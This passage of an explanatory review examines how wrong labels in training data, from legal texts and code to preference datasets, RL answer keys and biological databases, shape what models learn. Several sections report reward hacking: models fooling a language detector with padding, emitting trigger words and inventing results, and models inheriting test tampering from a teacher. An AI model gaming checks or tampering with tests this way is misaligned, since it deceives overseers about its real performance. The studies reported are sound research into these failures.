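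*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text whose builders responded by leaving out whole sources unless they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence.

### What repetition does to an error

A model is more likely to learn an error that is repeated in its training text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted passages into pretraining text between 0 and 256 times and compared the resulting models with models trained without the insertions. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Models could also forget a passage that appeared only early in training.

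The relative frequency of competing answers also matters. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes an experiment in which existing models were trained further on data that varied how often each of two rival answers appeared. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the models shifted towards the more frequent answer. The average effect was about ten times as large for Ministral as for Llama, so frequency alone would not predict what a given model answers.

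Consistent errors are harder to filter out than random ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the two solutions equal probability. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave 59% to the correct solution. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it gave 48.8%, close to an even split.

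An error in a law resembles systematic label noise because every site that copies the passage repeats the same wrong words. But Krestnikov's models were tiny, and one type of consistent error was partly filtered out, so the result may not carry over to large models trained on ordinary text.

### What deduplication removes

Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training. If 1,000 websites copy the French directive with its "one year" and one site has the corrected text, removing identical copies leaves one copy of each version, which greatly reduces the error's share of the text. If the 1,000 sites instead explain the rule in their own words, deduplication leaves them all, and the error still outnumbers the correction by 1,000 to one.

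Deduplication can also remove the correction. Many programs treat two documents as duplicates if they share most of their short word sequences. A directive of 10,000 words contains 9,996 overlapping five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them. The original and corrected versions therefore share 9,991 of 10,001 distinct sequences (assuming no repeats), or 99.9%. The program will keep only one version, which may be the uncorrected one.

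Bugs in computer code can stay in training data after developers have fixed them. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared a large training collection, The Stack v2, with the public history of software projects. About 17% of the file versions had a newer version, and roughly 17% of those had one that fixed a bug, which comes to about 3% of the collection. In a smaller, heavily deduplicated edition, the share with a later bug fix was about 1.5%, though other filters had also been applied, so deduplication may not explain the whole difference. The smaller edition still contained 19,944 file versions with known security flaws that later versions fixed.

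Jahanshahi and Mockus identified the fixes from keywords in programmers' notes, and three of the 20 they checked were not clearly bug fixes. They did not test whether models trained on the old files write less secure code.

### The missing link between corpus and answer

Researchers have found corrected errors in training datasets and, separately, models that give the wrong versions. Controlled experiments show that repeated text can change what a model produces. None of this shows that a particular wrong answer came from a particular document. The five models that Gracia questioned may never have trained on EurlexResources, and their answers could have come from other copies of the same laws or from guessing.

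Gracia tried to test the connection by comparing a model trained on legal text that included EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. Gracia predicted that the legal model would prefer the wrong wording at least five percentage points more often. The legal model preferred the wrong wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The general model had already been trained on web text, which may have included the same laws, so the comparison could have missed a real effect.

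The best-known case outside the laboratory is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s, where scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. The phrase later appeared in papers from Iran, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. In the team's tests, GPT-3 consistently completed fragments of the original papers with the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not.

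Based on what is known about each model's training data, Snoswell and colleagues think the models most likely picked up the phrase from Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers, but it is unclear how many of their authors got it from a model. If some did, the error went from papers into a model and back into papers, a loop like the one in GenBank.

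A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one gets the original laws and the other gets the corrected laws, and then ask both the same questions. Wei and colleagues have used this design for book passages, biographies and test questions. For official corrections, it would show how many wrong answers disappear when the source text is right.

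## What does a wrong label do to a model trained on it?

Random label errors mostly make training slower or more expensive, because the correct labels outnumber them. Systematic errors do more damage, because they give the model a consistent pattern to learn, and more data of the same kind only repeats it. In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to produce more of whatever a faulty checker rewards.

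### Why scattered errors average out

Training works much like a majority vote among similar examples, so a model overcomes scattered errors but learns systematic ones. If some photographs of chanterelles are labelled with other names at random, nothing visible distinguishes them from the correctly labelled photographs, so the best prediction is still "chanterelle". If the labeller mistakes every false chanterelle, a similar-looking species, for a true one, the wrong labels all go with the same visible features, and the model learns to make the same mistake.

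Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out the cost of random errors when there are only two classes. Let *h* be the probability that a label is flipped to the opposite class, and consider a candidate rule that differs from the true rule on a share *d* of examples. The candidate disagrees with a noisy label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

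*d*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *d*)*h* = *h* + *d*(1 − 2*h*)

The true rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of just *h*, so it still has the fewest disagreements on average, by a margin of *d*(1 − 2*h*). Noise shrinks the margin, and telling two rates apart takes an amount of data that grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. The data needed therefore grows roughly as

1 ÷ (1 − 2*h*)²

| Labels flipped (*h*) | Data needed, relative to no flips |
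|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The result assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, independently of the others, and that this chance is below one half. It also assumes that the examples themselves are undamaged and that the learner picks from a finite list of rules that includes the true one. The learner must be able to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, which Angluin and Laird showed can be impractical even for simple kinds of rule. The formula gives a sufficient amount of data, but a smaller amount may also be enough.

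The most important of these assumptions is that error rates are equal, as one of the paper's examples shows. Items of type *A* make up 10% of the data and items of type *B* the other 90%, and the right label for both is "yes". The labels are wrong for 60% of *A* and 48% of *B*, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels. A rule that says "no" to *A* and "yes" to *B* disagrees with only 47.2%. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels therefore gives the wrong rule, and a larger sample makes that outcome more certain. This happens because the error rate for *A* is above one half, even though the average is below it. The collector who cannot tell two species apart is an extreme case, because every label on the rarer species is wrong.

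### Image classifiers and human mistakes

Large neural networks can memorise individual wrong labels, but they can also learn to classify accurately from very noisy data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. The network still classified more than 90% of test pictures correctly.

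Counting the labels helps explain this. If each clean label is accompanied by a hundred random ones spread over ten digits, each digit gets about ten random labels, and the clean label brings the correct digit to about 11. About 89% of the labels are wrong, but the right answer is still the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with *K* classes and enough data, certain networks can approach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes. Their proof assumes that the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Rolnick and colleagues also got good results with errors biased towards easily confused classes, though they needed more training data whenever labels were noisy.

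*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected human labels for the CIFAR image sets and found that mistakes depended on what was in the picture, with annotators often confusing similar-looking classes. Many training methods designed for noisy labels performed very differently on these labels than on artificial noise, and the human errors were generally harder to overcome.

The gap doesn't appear in every experiment. *LARP* (2025) used one of the same sets of human labels, 17% of them wrong, and got results similar to those with uniform random noise. But it measured how much performance is lost by filtering a dataset once for several kinds of model, which may not depend much on which examples are mislabelled.

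### The audit of HH-RLHF

Anthropic's HH-RLHF is a widely used preference dataset with 160,800 pairs of replies for training and 8,552 for testing. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs whose labels conflict with those of similar conversations.

For each pair, they found the 15 conversations with the most similar prompts. They showed a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the two replies and recorded the probability that it would choose the one the person had chosen. They then repeated the test 15 times, each time first showing the model a different one of the similar conversations with its recorded preference. The pair's score is the average change in log probability, adjusted for the scores of its neighbours.

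A large fall and a large rise are both suspicious. A large fall means that the label looked reasonable until the model was given people's judgements of similar cases. Large rises occurred mostly where the model had initially rated the recorded choice very unlikely. Song and colleagues flagged roughly the most extreme 5% of pairs. They gave each one, with the neighbour that contradicted it most, to a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which decided whether either label was the wrong way round.

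In the test split, this procedure flagged 450 pairs and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. No person checked them. When Song and colleagues gave the same cases to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The confirmed errors are 2.2%, 1.4% or 0.4% of the test split, depending on how many models must agree.

The number of wrong labels could be much higher. Gemini marked 31.5% of the flagged pairs as mislabelled, but it also marked 18.4% of pairs picked at random. If those verdicts are right, more than 1,500 test labels are wrong and the audit found only a fraction. If Gemini marks too many labels as wrong, some of the 191 are sound labels on which people and models differ. Three other models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the 191, compared with about 37% of the whole split. This supports Gemini's verdicts,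 but language models may share preferences that people don't have.

In the training split, the same method flagged 8,500 pairs and led to 3,873 records that Gemini judged faulty. In some, the rater had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Song and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on all the data, including the faulty records. The trained model preferred the recorded choice in 71% of a clean sample but in only 41% of the faulty records. It had mostly learned the opposite of the faulty labels, because similar pairs with opposite preferences had more influence on it.

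That helps explain why repairing the data made little difference. Song and colleagues reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 pairs, about 2.4% of the training set, then trained a new model from scratch. The table shows how often each model preferred the reply labelled as better.

| Test data | Trained on original data | Trained on repaired data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test split | 68.45% | 68.96% | 0.51 points |
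| Test split with the 191 errors repaired or removed | 69.18% | 69.77% | 0.59 points |

Deleting every flagged training pair, without using Gemini, worked almost as well. It gave the largest gain on the 142 test pairs whose labels the audit had reversed, but that gain of 3.5 points amounts to only five pairs. Each figure comes from a single training run. Song and colleagues also continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds for each dataset, and every model trained on repaired data scored higher on the reversed pairs than every model trained on the original data. The benefit is probably real but small.

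### False rewards and missed rewards

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a checker compares each one with an answer key or runs it through tests. A solution that passes gets a reward of 1, and one that fails gets 0. The training algorithm makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If all the solutions to a problem get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

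A false reward goes to a wrong solution and makes the model more likely to produce it again. A missed reward occurs when the checker rejects a correct solution, so the model loses a useful signal. A wrong answer key can cause both. With the GSM8K key that gives 150 apples instead of 240, the checker rejects every correct solution and rewards any that arrives at 150.

The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the model can produce that wrong answer itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls the label "active" if it can and "inactive" if it can't. Training on an active label teaches the model the wrong answer, while an inactive label means it learns nothing from that problem.

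For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a result much like the one from 1988. Let *f* be the share of wrong solutions that the checker rewards and *m* the share of correct ones that it rejects. The direction of learning depends on

*J* = 1 − *f* − *m*

If *p* is the share of the model's solutions that are wrong, then in their simplified model it changes at the rate

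d*p*/d*t* = −η × (*J* ÷ σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When *J* is positive, wrong solutions die out, and noise only affects how quickly. When *J* is zero, nothing improves on average, and when it is negative the model gets worse. If the checker flips both kinds of verdict at the same rate *h*, then *J* is 1 − 2*h*, the same quantity that sets the margin in Angluin and Laird's proof. The equation also shows that a model that never solves a problem (*p* = 1) can't start learning from it, however good the checker.

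Rad and colleagues' experiments on programming tasks reproduced the switch from learning to unlearning at *J* = 0. In the formula, false and missed rewards have the same effect, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues found false rewards somewhat more harmful than missed ones at the same *J*. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak score of 0.896 when the checker missed half the correct programs and rewarded 5% of wrong ones, and 0.878 when the two rates were swapped. Nearly all the results in that comparison come from one run each, and the paper warns against concluding from them that one kind of error is generally preferable.

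### When the model can trigger the error

The two kinds of error differ far more when they are systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. The team then introduced one fault at a time to the checker.

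| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
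| Accepts any reply containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

Models can learn to work around a checker that consistently fails to reward some correct answers. When the checker rejected replies in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its replies with repeated words that fooled the language detector. But if a checker rejected every correct answer in a subject, a model could not get a correct answer accepted by changing the language or wording.

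The two trigger words had different effects because they lead to different kinds of answer. A reply that begins with "Certainly" can still do the sum correctly. Rewarding "python" encouraged the models to write code, which they could not run, and then make up the result. Among triggers that usually appeared with wrong answers, those already common at the start of training did the most harm, while rare ones tended to disappear.

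The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models performed. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided rule apparently pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

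Faults like these also occur in checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that used a language model as the checker, and it tended to approve any reply that opened like a piece of reasoning. Eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, incomplete tests for programming problems raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, because the model did not learn to exploit the gaps.

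### How many wrong answer keys are too many?

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) challenged earlier claims that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that many answers in a published set of supposedly wrong, model-generated answers to mathematics problems were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They removed 16.4% of the set.

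Training on the remaining wrong answers produced scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and algorithms designed for noisy data did not close it. The wrong answers came from the same model that Zhu and Kang were training, so training reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. The model produced these answers easily and received more than twice as much reward as it did when trained on correct ones.

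Zhu and Kang's test of human errors is more relevant to published datasets. The BIRD dataset pairs questions with database queries that should answer them. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Five models trained on the original 600 scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected versions. This is strong evidence that annotators' mistakes can do real damage, although few datasets contain so many mistakes, and a larger sample might have reduced the effect of the scattered ones.

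Other experiments found that models tolerated more wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Having up to 30% of the keys wrong made little difference in most settings. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse when 50% were wrong.

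Gupta and Joshi resolve much of the disagreement by separating random flips from wrong keys that match the model's own errors. That distinction doesn't explain the difference here, since both experiments used the model's own errors. Part of the difference may be in how the results are described, because a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise could be called either damage or "close" to the clean result. The effect also depends on the model. In one study in the review, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's score by about 4 points, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where *J* is still 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

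### Gains from random rewards

Surprisingly, rewards that have nothing to do with the answer can still improve some models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a standard test set. Its score rose by 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers, 24.1 when it was rewarded for wrong answers, and 21.4 when the rewards were random. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random rewards or got worse.

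Zhu and Kang found correct labels among the "wrong" ones, which could explain part of the 24.1-point gain but not the gain from coin-toss rewards, which use no labels. Shao and colleagues attribute the coin-toss gain to the training algorithm's limit on how fast probabilities can change, which favours habits the model already has. This model often writes code as it reasons, and its answers were right 61% of the time when it did so and 28% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%.

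Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could complete the rest in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such training activates memorised answers instead of reasoning. In Shao's results, correct keys had a much clearer advantage on competition problems written after the models' training data ended.

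Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They calculate that the limit on probability changes is too weak to provide a useful signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and other models, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the effect, and they cite work in which random rewards brought no consistent benefit. The cause is still unsettled. None of these results shows that label quality is unimportant, because a gain that needs no labels reflects abilities the model already had.

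### From a teacher model to its student

Developers often train a student model on labels or worked solutions written by a strong model, the teacher. If a teacher labels 100,000 photographs and its mistakes are scattered, the student can average them out and may even become more accurate than the teacher. But a teacher that confuses two species tends to do so every time, and the student learns the confusion as a rule. Having the same teacher label more photographs adds more of these inherited errors.

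Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models trained on a teacher's solutions, 1.2% of which tampered with the tests instead of solving the problem. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models also learned to cheat without the teacher's examples, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often models inherit cheating. The performance of those two stopped improving but did not collapse. Removing the tampered solutions before training prevented the inherited cheating.

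A model can also be trained on labels it produces itself. In one method, it answers each problem many times and its most common answer becomes the label. At the start of one such experiment, only 37% of these labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong solutions did not match the wrong label and so correctly earned no reward. Over longer training, the solutions became more alike, and more of the wrong ones were rewarded. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. This resembles the copying loop in GenBank, where each new record that repeats a name makes that name look better supported. Outside evidence can break the loop. In a third study, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to check.

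Correcting the teacher's labels helps if the student has not yet been trained, but it does not change a student that has already learned from them. Its developers have to train it again or add further training with correct labels, though further training may not remove the old behaviour. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating a faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps largely fixed the models that had stopped improving, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. If the student has already labelled data for other models, as an enzyme predictor might for a protein database, its developers would also have to find and relabel those data.

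### Which errors matter more where

Scattered errors usually do more harm in a test than in training. A model can learn the right answer despite some wrong labels, but it still loses a point wherever the test's answer key is wrong. In a rough comparison on HH-RLHF, repairing 2.4% of the training data raised the score on the original test by 0.51 points. Repairing or removing the 191 test errors, 2.2% of that split, raised the score of the model trained on the unrepaired data by 0.73 points. Correcting the test might hardly change the ranking of models, though, as in most of the benchmark audits.

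Systematic errors are worse in training than in a test, because a test can be corrected and its scores recalculated, while a mistake learned in training affects what the model does afterwards. In a test, marking a wrong answer right changes the score by one item, as does marking a right answer wrong. In training, false rewards for wrong answers are the most dangerous errors when the model can learn to trigger them.

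Errors are hardest to notice when they appear in both the training data and the test, because a model that learns the mistake scores higher for making it. BIRD's test questions had this problem, and Zhu and Kang used a version with 161 of the 498 corrected. With the original test, they could have underestimated the harm from bad training labels or missed it altogether.

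## What happens when AI models are trained on biological databases?

A model trained on a biological database can learn the database's wrong labels and apply them to new records. It can also make mistakes that have little to do with wrong labels. Both probably happened with an enzyme model trained on UniProt. The model scored highly on test data, but specialists judged more than half of its predictions for little-studied bacterial proteins to be wrong. Developers often take test labels from the same database as the training labels, so a model's test score rises when it repeats the database's mistakes.

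### An enzyme model and *E. coli*

An Enzyme Commission (EC) number describes what an enzyme does. Its four parts run from the broad type of reaction to, usually, the particular molecule the enzyme acts on. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe DeepECtransformer, a model that predicts EC numbers from protein sequences. They collected 22 million sequences from the April 2018 release of UniProt, nearly all from TrEMBL, where most labels come from software. They randomly assigned 80% of the sequences to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to testing.

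On test sequences, the model's F1 score was 0.96 with every prediction weighted equally and 0.81 with every EC number weighted equally. DIAMOND, a program that searches for similar sequences much as BLAST does, scored 0.73 and 0.54. The model also corrected at least one wrong label. UniProt listed an enzyme from an alga as a lactate dehydrogenase, but the model predicted malate dehydrogenase, and a laboratory test confirmed the prediction.

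Kim and colleagues then ran the model on 1,569 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* whose functions lacked good experimental evidence. It assigned EC numbers to 464 of them. The team tested three of these, chosen at random from predictions that older methods had missed, and each carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube. KAIST, the Korean university where the model was developed, announced the result as the discovery of 464 enzymes.

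In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared each of 453 of the predictions with UniProt, other databases and published experiments.

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but vaguer than UniProt's own label | 27 | 6% |
| Correct, and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
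| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Refuted by published evidence | 119 | 26% |
| Implausible repeats of the same EC number | 126 | 28% |

The preprint's counts were slightly different. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) gives them as 135 predictions already in UniProt and 148 repeats. In the journal version, 37% of the predictions were correct and 54% conflicted with the evidence. The case against the repeats is less direct than the case against the 119 because it rests mainly on the protein families involved. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues say that most, but not all, of the repeats were errors.

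Of the 136 correct predictions that were not new, 121 matched an EC number in UniProt. About 105 of those numbers were already in the version used for training, so the model may simply have repeated what it had learned. UniProt added the other 16 or so later, so those could be genuine predictions. But a prediction counted as correct if it matched UniProt, so if UniProt is wrong about one of these proteins, the model's mistake was counted as correct.

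The gap between 0.96 on the test set and 37% on *E. coli* has at least two causes. The *E. coli* proteins were harder, because biologists had already labelled the easy ones. The random split also put close relatives of the training proteins in the test set. In *EC-Bench*, a January 2026 comparison of enzyme models, the best F1 score for complete EC numbers fell from 0.64 to 0.52 when the test proteins were less similar to the training data.

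### The dispute over YciO

Thomas recounts that de Crécy-Lagard became suspicious because she had studied one of the three laboratory-tested proteins, YciO, more than ten years earlier. The model had labelled YciO as having the same function as a related protein, TsaC, which makes a compound that cells use to modify transfer RNA, a molecule involved in building proteins. If the two proteins did the same job, YciO should be able to replace TsaC, but *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it makes extra YciO.

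Kim and colleagues did detect the predicted reaction, and YciO's activity was 6 to 13 times the published values for the corresponding enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared YciO with TsaC from *E. coli*, at the same concentration and under similar conditions, and found YciO about 20,000 times less active. Their comparison is more relevant because the question is what YciO does in *E. coli*, and the genetic evidence supports their result. YciO probably evolved from a copy of the TsaC gene and may retain a trace of TsaC's activity. Its shape and neighbouring genes suggest that it helps process ribosomal RNA, but its function is still unknown.

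De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also assessed the predictions for the other two proteins, accepting the one for YgfF and calling the one for YjdM uncertain. YjdM performs the predicted reaction in a test tube, but other evidence suggests that *E. coli* does not use it that way. Laboratory tests were positive for all three proteins, but only YgfF's function is now reasonably secure.

Kim's team does not appear to have published a direct reply to the criticism. *Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review from the same laboratory, repeats the model's test scores and attributes the weaknesses of such models mainly to scarce and unbalanced data, but does not discuss the criticism.

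### Wrong labels or a faulty model?

Nobody has traced each of the 245 rejected predictions to its cause, but some contain clues. For example, the training sequence most similar to YciO was labelled with TsaC's function. The model made a transfer error if that sequence really was a TsaC protein, but inherited the error if it was a mislabelled YciO protein. Neither paper establishes which happened.

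The prediction for YciO is one of 42 refuted predictions that gave a protein the function of a paralog, a related protein that arose when a gene was duplicated. This kind of error is also common in the databases, where Schnoes and colleagues found that most wrong labels were too specific. A model trained on such labels could learn to make the same error. It could also do so after training on entirely correct labels, if it had too few examples to tell the paralogs apart.

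The repeats are harder to attribute to wrong labels. The model labelled 12 of the proteins as histidine kinases, a common kind of bacterial enzyme, although experiments had shown that eight of them do something else. None of the 12 resembles a known histidine kinase, so a similarity search would have found no histidine kinase to copy the label from. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a sequence gives a model too little information, the model predicts labels that are common in its training data. If they are right, these errors would occur even if every histidine kinase in UniProt were labelled correctly.

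They tested the idea by estimating how much each position in a protein contributed to the prediction. In correct predictions, a few positions contributed heavily, often in parts of the protein known to be important for its function, while hardly any position stood out in wrong predictions. A developer might use this difference to withhold doubtful predictions, but the published profiles are averages over groups of proteins and may not help identify individual bad predictions.

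The model made some errors because it lacked relevant information. For example, it predicted that the *E. coli* protein YjhQ makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. A biologist can rule this out by checking which other enzymes the bacterium has, but the model processes only one protein sequence at a time.

Models do not always repeat a database's errors. Experimenters who tested 122 representative proteins from one enzyme class concluded that at least 78% of the class had the wrong label. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* reports that the HiFi-NN model did not assign that label to 86% of the class's sequences from 2017 and 90% of those from 2019. These percentages show that a model's labels can differ from a database's on a large scale, but they don't prove that HiFi-NN withheld the label from the right proteins or that the labels it assigned instead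 were correct.

### Fungal classifiers and their test sets

Ecologists who need to name thousands of fungal sequences can use a trained classifier instead of BLAST. In *Mycofier*, Delgado-Serrano, Restrepo and colleagues (2016) built an early one for ITS1, part of the ITS region. It named the genus correctly 87% of the time, but the training and test sequences came from the same collection. *CNN_FunBar*, a 2023 paper on a later classifier, reports that this collection came from GenBank.

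A test set taken from the same collection as the training data can't expose consistently wrong names, because it contains them too. *GAC-BiT-CNN* (November 2026), which describes an enzyme classifier, reports that curators had reviewed only 5.7% of the positive examples used for training and testing. It warns that systematic errors could lead the model partly to reproduce the software that labelled the rest. Another test used a separate curated set, but that set overlaps with the main data.

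UNITE provides far more fungal sequences than the early classifiers used, and curators have corrected some of the names. *HFTC*, published in October 2025, describes a classifier built from an initial set of 6.5 million UNITE sequences. Its developers removed about 1.3 million sequences with missing or ambiguous names. They then removed another 295,108 from species hypotheses with fewer than ten sequences, partly because they considered small groups more likely to contain wrong names.

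That filter should remove many isolated mistakes, but it won't catch a wrong name that people have copied often. In *Xylodon*, for example, 188 records of one species had the same incorrect name. UNITE also assigns names to whole clusters, so near-identical sequences in the training and test data can share a wrong name. A stricter test would use sequences from type specimens and exclude them from training. GenBank has such sequences for more than 21,000 fungal species.

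Comparing several classifiers can also expose doubtful names. *Convolutional neural networks improve fungal classification*, published in 2020, compared two neural networks with BLAST and an older classifier. All four did poorly on certain groups, including the species *Fusarium oxysporum* and *Penicillium chrysogenum*, and the study suggested that taxonomists may need to reclassify them. The names may be wrong, as with the ImageNet pictures that every classifier misclassified, or the sequences may be too similar to separate, in which case better labels would not help.

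### Photographs of animals and fungi

Non-specialists labelled the wild animals in ImageNet and made many mistakes. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts, each with at least graduate-level training in the relevant animal group, to check all 13,450 validation images in the dataset's 269 wild animal categories. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong, with rates from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 categories, at least half the images were mislabelled.

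The photographers, whose descriptions guided the original image search, could not necessarily identify the animals, and neither could the online workers who confirmed the labels. In the "crane" category, 22% of the pictures showed other birds, mostly herons and egrets. Some of the categories themselves were also faulty. Experts found that about 12% of the categories overlapped with another, as "meerkat" did with "mongoose", since a meerkat is a kind of mongoose.

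The worst category was the black-footed ferret, a rare and mostly nocturnal North American species. All but one or two of its 50 pictures showed something else, nearly always a pet ferret. A model that can tell the two apart scores 4% at most in this category, while one that labels every pet ferret a black-footed ferret scores close to 100%. Luccioni and Rolnick did not check the training images, but if those contain the same mistake, a model would learn it and score higher on the test as a result.

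DNA evidence can reveal shared errors in the labels of fungal photographs because it doesn't depend on appearance. *FungiTastic* (2024) describes a large image collection with an ordinary test set of 48,378 observations and a separate one of 2,041 observations backed by DNA sequencing. The photographs come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) reports that expert mycologists reviewed and labelled each observation in the atlas.

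If experts confuse two similar species, the training labels and the ordinary test labels may both contain the mistake, but a DNA-based name probably won't. A model that did much worse on the sequenced set than on the ordinary test set might therefore have learned the experts' errors. The sequenced specimens might also be harder to identify, since mycologists have more reason to sequence a fungus they can't identify by eye. The sequenced set covers 725 species or other categories, compared with 2,829 in the training data. DNA-based names can also be wrong if the reference sequences used to assign them are mislabelled.

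### When predictions return to the database

People who copy names from BLAST results add a few wrong records at a time, but a model can label an entire database. Kim and colleagues applied their model to 128 million protein sequences from 70,600 genomes and released the results for others to use. If databases adopt such predictions and developers train new models on them, the training data can include the earlier model's mistakes.

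Pop and colleagues call this a self-feeding loop. The loop existed before modern AI, since software had already assigned most enzyme labels in UniProt, but they argue that generative models could make it much larger. The Protein Data Bank began as an archive of protein structures measured by experiment, and now offers five times as many structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold as experimental ones. It can keep the two kinds apart because their sources are known. Pop and colleagues know of no software that can recognise computer-generated data when the source is not given, so databases depend on submitters to disclose it.

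They concede that past errors seem to have done limited harm, which is a reason for caution about predictions of collapse. The YciO case is another reason, because UniProt still listed the protein as uncharacterised in August 2024, nine months after Kim and colleagues published their prediction. Nobody has yet measured the full loop in a working database.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with the RDP classifier, a program that names bacteria and some fungi from the frequencies of short fragments of their DNA. In *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers*, Muralidharan, Fox and Pop (2024) used it to name 112,435 bacterial sequences from a study of childhood diarrhoea. They then added one of these sequences to the training data under the name the classifier had given it, retrained the classifier and named the whole set again.

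In one trial, researchers added an artificial sequence to a classifier's training data. The sequence lay between two genera, *Dialister* and *Allisonella*, and the classifier had named it *Allisonella*. After retraining, the classifier changed 1,596 of the 1,811 sequences it had named *Dialister* to *Allisonella*. Real sequences usually had far less effect. When the researchers added 995 of them one at a time, the median number of changed names was three, but the average was about 233 because a few sequences changed thousands.

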